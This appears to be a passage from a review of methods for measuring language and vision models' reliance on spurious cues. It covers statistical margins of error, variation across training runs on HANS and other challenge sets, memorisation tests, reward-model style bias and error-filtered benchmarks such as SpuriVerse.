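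Suppose a model trained on labels alone gets 246 of the 333 conflict pairs right, and a model trained with explanations gets 253 right, a difference of 2.1 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of pairs, the margin of error on that difference would be 6.6 points. Now suppose they answered the same pairs and differed on 33 of them, with the second model right on 20 and the first on 13. The margin is then 3.4 points, about half as large but still larger than the difference.

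Ross and colleagues measured an actual improvement of 2.04 points, with a standard error of 0.91 across runs. That is fair evidence that explanations help on these 333 pairs, but weaker evidence for conflict pairs in general. The margin for an average of five runs should be somewhat smaller than in the example, because some disagreements between two single runs are due to chance and tend to average out.

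Wang measured how much averaging over several answers to each question can reduce chance variation in language models' scores. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the difference in scores must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

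Matching does not make the estimate of a single model's gap more precise, because no pair is in both subsets. It does help when comparing the gaps of two models, but small subsets still limit the precision. If the two models in the example also disagreed on 8 of the 76 aligned pairs, four in each direction, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 8 points, while the change Ross and colleagues measured was 2 points.

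All these margins assume independent questions. When several questions share a passage or a template, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, and the formula underestimates the error. Miller corrects for this by adding the correlations within each group of questions. On DROP, where 9,622 questions cover only 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole groups of related items instead of single items, which is another standard remedy. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

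### Choosing a model with two images per group

Small groups are also a problem when researchers use them to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, tested methods for correcting image models that rely on a cue. To imitate fields such as medicine, where data are scarce, they limited most of their datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images. Each rare group, such as blond men, had 8 training and 2 validation images.

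For most methods, they chose the settings with the best validation accuracy averaged over four groups. With two images in a group, one image moves this average by 12.5 points. A model that recognises only half of all blond men has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so a search over many settings is likely to find some models that look much better than they are. The corrected models did score higher on the validation set than on the test set in every case.

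One method removes the direction that represents the cue from a chosen layer of the network. When the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were the only rare group, the model did best on the validation images with layer 1 but on the test images with layer 6. Another method penalises the model for being sensitive to the cue. Delzer and Bender tried it on a task about smiling faces, with group labels from an automatic tool. The model they selected averaged 57.0% over the groups in a large test set, while another of the 20 best candidates would have reached about 69%. The tool was often wrong about the rare groups, which made this case worse.

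Similar problems appeared on a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the rare groups were larger. The selected model scored 76.6%, and a model that differed in one setting scored 81.1%. However, the test set for this task has only about 150 images, so that difference could be due to chance too.

### A hundred runs of the same model

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) measured the variation between training runs by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

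On MultiNLI's validation pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, the template-based challenge set, they all did well when the answer was entailment. But on the overlap examples where the answer is non-entailment, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Those examples come in five types:

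| Type | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
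| Nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A researcher who trained BERT once could therefore have concluded either that it nearly always misclassifies subject-object swaps or that it usually classifies them correctly. Every run would have led to the same conclusion about passives.

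BERT's original score of 16% on these examples is one standard deviation below the mean of the 100 runs, which is within normal variation. Min and colleagues reached 73% by adding swapped sentences to the training data. That score is well above all 100 ordinary runs, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller improvements are harder to judge. With a standard deviation of 12 points, two training methods must differ by about 33 points on these examples for a comparison of one run each to be convincing. With five runs each, they must still differ by about 15 points.

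McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. This is plausible because so few MultiNLI pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. Later work supports the idea that the solutions are distinct. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models that do well on the overlap examples and models that follow the heuristic lie in separate "basins", meaning that gradually changing the weights from one kind of model to the other passes through models that fit the training data worse.

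The same contrast appears in newer models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same instructions with three random seeds and tested them for human-like cognitive biases. Some bias scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, while scores on the general knowledge test MMLU varied less. Scores on ordinary tests can also be unstable. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy over five seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on the entailment dataset RTE and about 0.3 points on Quora Question Pairs.

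### Why template-based tests vary more

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why some tests vary so much more between runs than others. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy on *N* examples is the average of these values, and its variance across runs has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum covers every pair with i < j

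The single-example variances measure how often runs disagree about each example, and the covariances measure whether a run that gets one example right also tends to get others right.

Suppose a test has 1,000 examples and each run has a 50% chance of getting any one of them right. The score on each example then has a variance of 0.25. If the examples are independent, the covariances are zero, and the standard deviation of the accuracy is √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. If every pair of examples instead has a correlation of 0.1, each covariance is 0.025, and the standard deviation rises to about 15.9 points, as if the test had about ten independent examples. Adding more examples of the same kind would barely help, because the standard deviation can't fall below 15.8 points.

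Zhou and colleagues trained several models ten times each. To compare tests of different sizes, they multiplied each standard deviation by the square root of the number of examples and divided the result by the same figure for MultiNLI. They call this the normalised deviation. If only the number of examples mattered, it would be about 1 for every test. The results for the smaller version of BERT were:

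| Test | Normalised deviation | Standard deviation of accuracy | Part from single examples | Part from covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI-hard | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 10.95 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 13.65 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

The last three columns are in percentage points, and the two parts combine as squares. SNLI-hard, the subset that a hypothesis-only model got wrong, is as stable as MultiNLI for its size. HANS and the numerical stress test are more than ten times less stable, almost entirely because of covariances. (The overall figure for HANS is only 1.51 points because most of its categories barely vary. The overlap examples where the answer is non-entailment make up just a sixth of it.)

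Sentences built from the same template share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so a run that learns to handle one usually handles the others too. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples and found that the highly correlated ones formed blocks that matched the templates. The pairs in SNLI-hard come from many different captions and workers, so whether a run gets one pair right has little to do with whether it gets another right.

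In EQUATE, a collection of inference problems about numbers, BERT's normalised deviation was 1.03 on the natural part and 13.17 on the synthetic part. The instability therefore doesn't come from numerical reasoning itself, although the two parts may differ in other ways.

Shared templates also make a test look larger than it is. The five types of overlap sentence in the table above contain 5,000 pairs. Their mean score of 28% has a standard error of 0.6 points if the pairs are treated as independent, but 8 points if each type is treated as a single observation. The types were chosen deliberately rather than sampled at random, but the larger figure is still a better guide to how much BERT's score might differ on other constructions.

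Choosing a model's best checkpoint (a version saved during training) does not reliably reduce the chance variation in its scores. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of each challenge set to choose the checkpoint and the other 20% to test it. BERT's mean score on the numerical stress test rose from 41.1% to 48.2%, and the standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 2.6 points. On the "and true is true" stress test, however, the standard deviation tripled from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

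### Whether the differences between runs are real

One training run can score higher than another because it produced a better model or because it was lucky on the test examples. To separate these explanations, Jordan (2023, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*) trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

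Jordan also derived a formula for the variation between runs that would remain with unlimited test images. The formula subtracts the single-example variances from the total variance, which leaves almost exactly the covariance part of Zhou and colleagues' equation. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.03 points with unlimited test images.

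Scores can vary more by chance when the test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated that the real standard deviation of their scores was 0.03 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.26 on sketches of the same kinds of object. He did not find out why the scores varied more on sketches.

By this reasoning, the large covariances on HANS show that the runs really differ in how they handle these sentences, most likely because some rely on word overlap more than others. The small covariances on SNLI-hard are harder to interpret, because the runs may all rely on hypothesis cues to a similar degree, or they may rely on different cues whose effects cancel out over a varied set of pairs.

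Little variation is not a good sign in itself, either. BERT's scores on passives hardly varied because every run failed.

### What to report

The number of training runs a study needs depends on the kind of claim it makes. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. A researcher checking whether a released model relies on a cue can test that model alone and needs to consider only the variation from the choice of test examples. A claim that one training method reduces reliance more than another requires several runs of each.

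For claims about procedures, Sellam and colleagues propose the *Multi-Bootstrap*, which covers both sources of variation in a single interval:

1. Draw a random sample of the training runs, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original study.
2. Draw a random sample of the test examples in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score of the sampled runs on the sampled examples.
4. Repeat this many times and use the spread of the averages as the interval.

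The procedure compares two methods on the same sampled examples. If the runs also come in pairs that start from the same pretrained model, the procedure keeps each pair together. For a template-based test, it would make sense to draw whole templates in the second step, following the advice on related items.

An evaluation needs both enough runs and enough examples, because more of one does not make up for too few of the other. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the runs contributed a standard error of 1.5 points to the gap and the choice of examples contributed about 4.4, so training more models would have reduced the total error very little. On the overlap examples in HANS, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, and generating another 5,000 sentences from the same templates would not reduce that variation.

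Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers train each model several times and report both parts of the variance along with the mean. The single-example part measures how consistently the model answers a given question, and a large covariance part is a sign that many of the examples are effectively the same question. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the number of groups they come from. For a filtered subset, this means giving the sizes of the aligned and conflict subsets separately, since the smaller one can account for most of the gap's margin of error. For HANS, it means reporting that the 30,000 pairs come from thirty templates, and giving the range of scores for each type of sentence, because the overall average hides most of the variation.

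## General-purpose models with unknown training data

McCoy and colleagues could count the MultiNLI pairs that fit the overlap heuristic because they knew what their models had trained on. A typical large language model learns from an enormous and mostly undisclosed collection of web text, so nobody outside the company that built it can make such a count. Evaluators therefore have to guess which cues the model has learned. They also can't use their best control, retraining the model on data where the cue fails. And since most challenge sets are public, the model may have trained on the answers.

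### Cues or memorised test items

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tries to separate these last two explanations by deleting words from test items. If a model can still label an NLI pair after every noun has gone, it must be using a cue in the remaining words or a memory of the item. The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

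When the nouns were removed, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI's writers were trying to fool models and left fewer cues in the hypotheses.

Memorisation does not explain the difference. The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of two of the models they tested, for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI pairs and of more than 70% of pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI, so memorisation should have helped more on ANLI. Four open models also did about equally well on damaged items whether or not the premise appeared in that data. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

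The researchers then made 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some under MultiNLI's instructions and others under rules that excluded the best-known cues. The ranges below cover eight models, except the last row, which covers seven.

| | MultiNLI style | Without the known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
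| Share kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

No model could have memorised these items, yet every model kept more accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others when the nouns were removed. Deleting small words such as "not" and "never", which carry many of the cues, reversed this advantage. So the models have learned which labels these cues usually indicate.

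Models that can use such cues may not need them, as Srikanth and Rudinger argued about partial-input models. On intact items, each model scored only 1 to 5 points higher in the MultiNLI style. The items may have been too easy to show a larger benefit, because the researchers kept only those on which volunteers had agreed with the intended label.

Results on a filtered subset are similar. The researchers split MultiNLI with a hypothesis-only classifier much like that of Gururangan and colleagues. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy pairs and 87.4% on the hard ones, a gap of 6 points, while DIIN, the best of the 2018 models, had a gap of about 23. Part of the narrowing comes from higher overall accuracy. OLMo's error rate is still twice as high on hard pairs as on easy ones, compared with about three times as high for DIIN.

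Prompted models may also favour one answer whatever the question, a problem that fine-tuned models mostly avoid. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI items when their nouns were removed. Based on its raw scores, it appeared to keep 22% of its above-chance accuracy, but subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest raised that figure to 49%. The same correction would be useful on HANS, where a model that prefers the word "entailment" under a certain prompt gets the same lopsided scores as one that follows word overlap.

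### Old challenge sets and newer ones

HANS was still useful for distinguishing between models in 2024. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. All six did poorly on HANS with no worked examples in the prompt. They improved when given a few examples, and the larger models in each family did clearly better than the smaller ones.

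Madaan and colleagues also searched a training mix they had used for two of their own models for eight-word runs from HANS, and found almost none. This suggests the mix contained few copies of the test sentences, but such a search would miss new sentences made from the same templates. McCoy and colleagues found that training BERT on such sentences can produce a perfect score that doesn't always carry over to other sentence types. A high HANS score is therefore hard to interpret when a model's training data is undisclosed, though a low score is still informative.

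With contrast sets, a model's score on the edited questions should be compared with its score on the same questions before editing. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) tested models on the original versions of questions that experts had edited from DROP, a reading test that needs counting and arithmetic. Scores were notably lower than published DROP scores. The set-up was not at fault, since GPT-4o scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full test, in line with its published result. The questions that the experts edited seem to be harder than average, perhaps because 77% of them have numerical answers, against 62% in the full test. Comparing a new model's score on the edited questions with its published DROP score would therefore overestimate the effect of the edits.

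Strong models still show large drops on newer challenge sets. *Caliper* (2026) replaced nouns in CRASS and e-CARE, two tests of reasoning about causes and hypothetical events, to remove familiar words that might give the answer away. Nine frontier models lost an average of 29.6 points on CRASS and 18.0 on e-CARE. These figures probably overstate reliance on cues, because some questions about what would have happened require knowledge of the things involved, which a model can't apply once their names are gone.

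*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) keeps the real words and varies whether the events are plausible. A model that guesses who did what from plausibility will be right on the plausible sentences and wrong on the implausible ones. On easy questions about the simplest sentences, Claude scored 99.2% when the events were plausible and 95.4% when they were implausible. At the sixth level of complexity, those scores fell to 80.9% and 43.0%, so it apparently relied on plausibility when the grammar became hard to follow.

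Step-by-step reasoning raised those two scores to about 95% and 92%, nearly closing the gap. This is good evidence that the model can handle the implausible sentences. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more from reasoning on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones, so the remedy doesn't work equally well for every model.

### When a true statement does not follow

In NLI, a general-purpose model's prior knowledge can act as a spurious cue. The premise "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", because a company can own another without having bought it. But Google did buy YouTube, so a model that answers from memory will label the pair an entailment.

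In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) built conflict subsets without access to any training data, using whether the model considers the hypothesis true as the cue. They used 1,784 premise-hypothesis pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset in which the entailment holds in one direction only. For each pair, they showed the model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They put the pair in the conflict subset if the model answered "true" but the correct label was "no entailment", or if it answered "false" or "unknown" but the correct label was "entailment".

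McKenna and colleagues' second cue was word frequency. Specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, as "sprint" is rarer than "run". A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the premise has the rarer wording. McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words in books, as a substitute for the unknown training text, and dropped the third of pairs with the most similar frequencies.

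The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect separation of entailments from the rest.

| Model | Memory points to the right answer | Memory misleads | Frequency points to the right answer | Frequency misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

The memory subsets have about 800 conflict pairs for each model, so sample size is not a concern. But each subset depends on that model's own memories, so the scores in the second column come from partly different questions. When the researchers instead used a majority vote of the three models to decide which hypotheses were true, the differences were 59, 47 and 52 points. GPT-3.5's difference had been 74 points on its own subset, which probably exaggerated the effect.

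The conflict pairs could still be harder for other reasons. To check, the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "location X", which keeps the inference the same but leaves the model no facts to recall about the names. Scores on the memory conflict pairs rose from 8.1 to 34.4 for LLaMA and from 31.5 to 46.6 for PaLM, and rose less for GPT-3.5. A pair that was hard for another reason should not become easier when it loses information, so this is strong evidence that the remembered facts had been misleading the models.

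They got the same result after replacing each premise with an unrelated one about the same people or things, so that the hypothesis almost never followed. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41% of the hypotheses it had called true and 19% of the others. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these figures only to 39% and 18%.

All three models are old, but in a less extensive test in the same study, GPT-4 also did worse when what it had memorised pointed to the wrong answer. A related effect persists in 2026. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* includes an experiment on BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. Recent models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models most likely used biology learned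 in training. This is a problem if the user wants to know what a particular document supports, rather than just the correct answer.

### Answering from the options alone

Language models can often beat chance on multiple-choice tests when given only the answer options. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test measures how well models can do on a test this way, but not whether they still rely on the options alone when they are also given the question.

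Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, answered the second question with a cross between a challenge set and a filtered subset. They searched 7,611 existing commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer is also a wrong option for the other. If "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other, both questions can offer only these two options. A model that looks only at the options can't tell the two questions apart, so it can't do better than 50%.

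The search links any two questions that fit together, counting near-synonyms such as "rain" and "rainfall" as the same answer. A standard algorithm then picks as many links as possible without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions. People wrote all of these questions for ordinary tests, so the method needs no new ones and avoids most of the change in style they would bring. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the questions with randomly matched ones and found the wrong options more plausible in the 50 than in the random matches.

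Twelve language models ranked almost the same on the 820 questions as on the full collection. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt (about four of the 66 pairs of models changed order) and 0.91 with ten (about three pairs). Balepur and Rudinger conclude that no model got its rank mainly by relying on the answer options.

That conclusion holds for rankings, but it is weaker evidence about how much the models rely on the options. If all twelve models relied on them to a similar degree, they would all lose accuracy and keep their order. The new questions also have two options where the originals had up to eight, so a change in accuracy alone can't show how much a model relies on the options. A fairer comparison would give each original question two options, the correct one and a wrong one that is not the answer to a partner question.

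### Models that judge other models' answers

Developers use language models to grade answers, and they train *reward models*, which score answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. Length, tone and formatting can act as cues to an answer's quality, because better answers are often longer and tidier.

Researchers have built both kinds of test for such models. LLMBar (Zeng et al., 2023) is a hand-checked challenge set of 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction. In the adversarial part, the worse answer has some superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2024) has a correct and a subtly wrong answer to each prompt, each in a short, a detailed and a formatted version. Its hard comparisons are the conflict subset, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Leading reward models of the time averaged 46.6%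 on them, below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the errors are subtle, models could score this close to chance by missing them, so the score is evidence that style decided the outcome only when compared with the score on the easy comparisons.

Both tests start from cues that people had already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead finds cues automatically, with a program that searches a dataset for features linked to the label and then tests whether a model uses them. On MultiNLI, the program found word overlap and negation without being given either in advance. Of ten candidate features, it confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. This difference shows why the program has to test each model as well as search the dataset. The search and test also found several further correlations in RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward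 models.

### Starting from a model's mistakes

When nobody can count cues in the training data, a model's mistakes are a natural place to look for them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did this for questions about images:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a misleading feature of the image, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. That left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194.
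3. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The right answer was the same for all twenty.
4. They kept a question if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the feature.

The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 original questions and ten generated pictures for each, making 1,364 items including the originals. It combines a filtered subset with a challenge set, and the generated pictures provide a check that few filtered subsets have.

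With only ten pictures, a question can pass this check by chance. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whether or not the feature is there, and its answers to different pictures are independent. It would do at least 30 points worse with the feature in about 11% of cases. With three such models, the chance that at least one shows this drop, which is enough for the question to pass, is about 29%. Human review had already removed most of the doubtful cases, but some of the 124 features may not mislead models.

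Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including these five:

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score on the original images means little, since the images were selected because it got them wrong. The other models' scores are more informative. All were below chance, with the best at 37.9%, so these models tended to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. Either a shared cue or wrong labels missed in the review would explain this. The generated images are better evidence because they were not selected for GPT-4o's errors, and scores on them were mostly near chance.

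Asking models to reason step by step helped little. A prompt that warned of misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is about what guessing would give.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on generated images for some of the features, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on original images with features it had not trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to pay attention to the whole scene. A simpler explanation is that it may have learned to avoid obvious answers, because the most obvious answer was wrong in every training example. This would fit the fall in its accuracy on ordinary questions, from 81.2% to 67.2%. The obviousness of an answer would then be a new cue, like those that Liu, Schwartz and Smith found when they fine-tuned models on challenge sets.

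### Past errors and the newest models

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used past errors to test much newer models. They wrote simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them, and kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question and filtered them in a similar way. The final test has 136 families of four related questions, 544 in all. At least three of four people had solved the first question in each family.

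Filtering questions by errors tends to collect faulty ones, and it did here. The researchers removed 115 of the 251 families that people found easy enough, after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

Sixteen of the 18 evaluated models were released after the questions were finished. The strict score in the last column requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times.

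| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The high scores on one try don't prove that the new models have overcome a weakness of the old ones, because many of the original failures may have been occasional errors. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts, so a question that every model fails only one time in twenty would still have a 64% chance of entering the filtered subset.

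The strict score works like the consistency measure for contrast sets, and it falls quickly for the same reason. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its strict score would be 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. Failure on one question is therefore a weak predictor of failure on the others, which suggests that most failures come from details of a particular picture or wording rather than a missing skill. Different models often have trouble with the same details. In families where at least three models failed, the question failed most often accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had been assigned to questions at random.

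Few of these details look like spurious cues. Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the cause of one wrong answer for each of the 1,492 combinations of model and question that had any. A second model agreed on 84% of the combinations. Weighted by the number of wrong answers per combination, about 73% of the errors were in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Only 8% came from either answering a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepting a false premise. Past errors are thus a good way to find questions that the best models still get wrong, but here they mostly reveal problems with visual perception. SpuriVerse needed a human judgement and a set of altered pictures to identify cases where something in the image pointed to the wrong answer.

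Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Because the same model can look reliable or unreliable on text depending on this setting, evaluators need to report the setting with the score.
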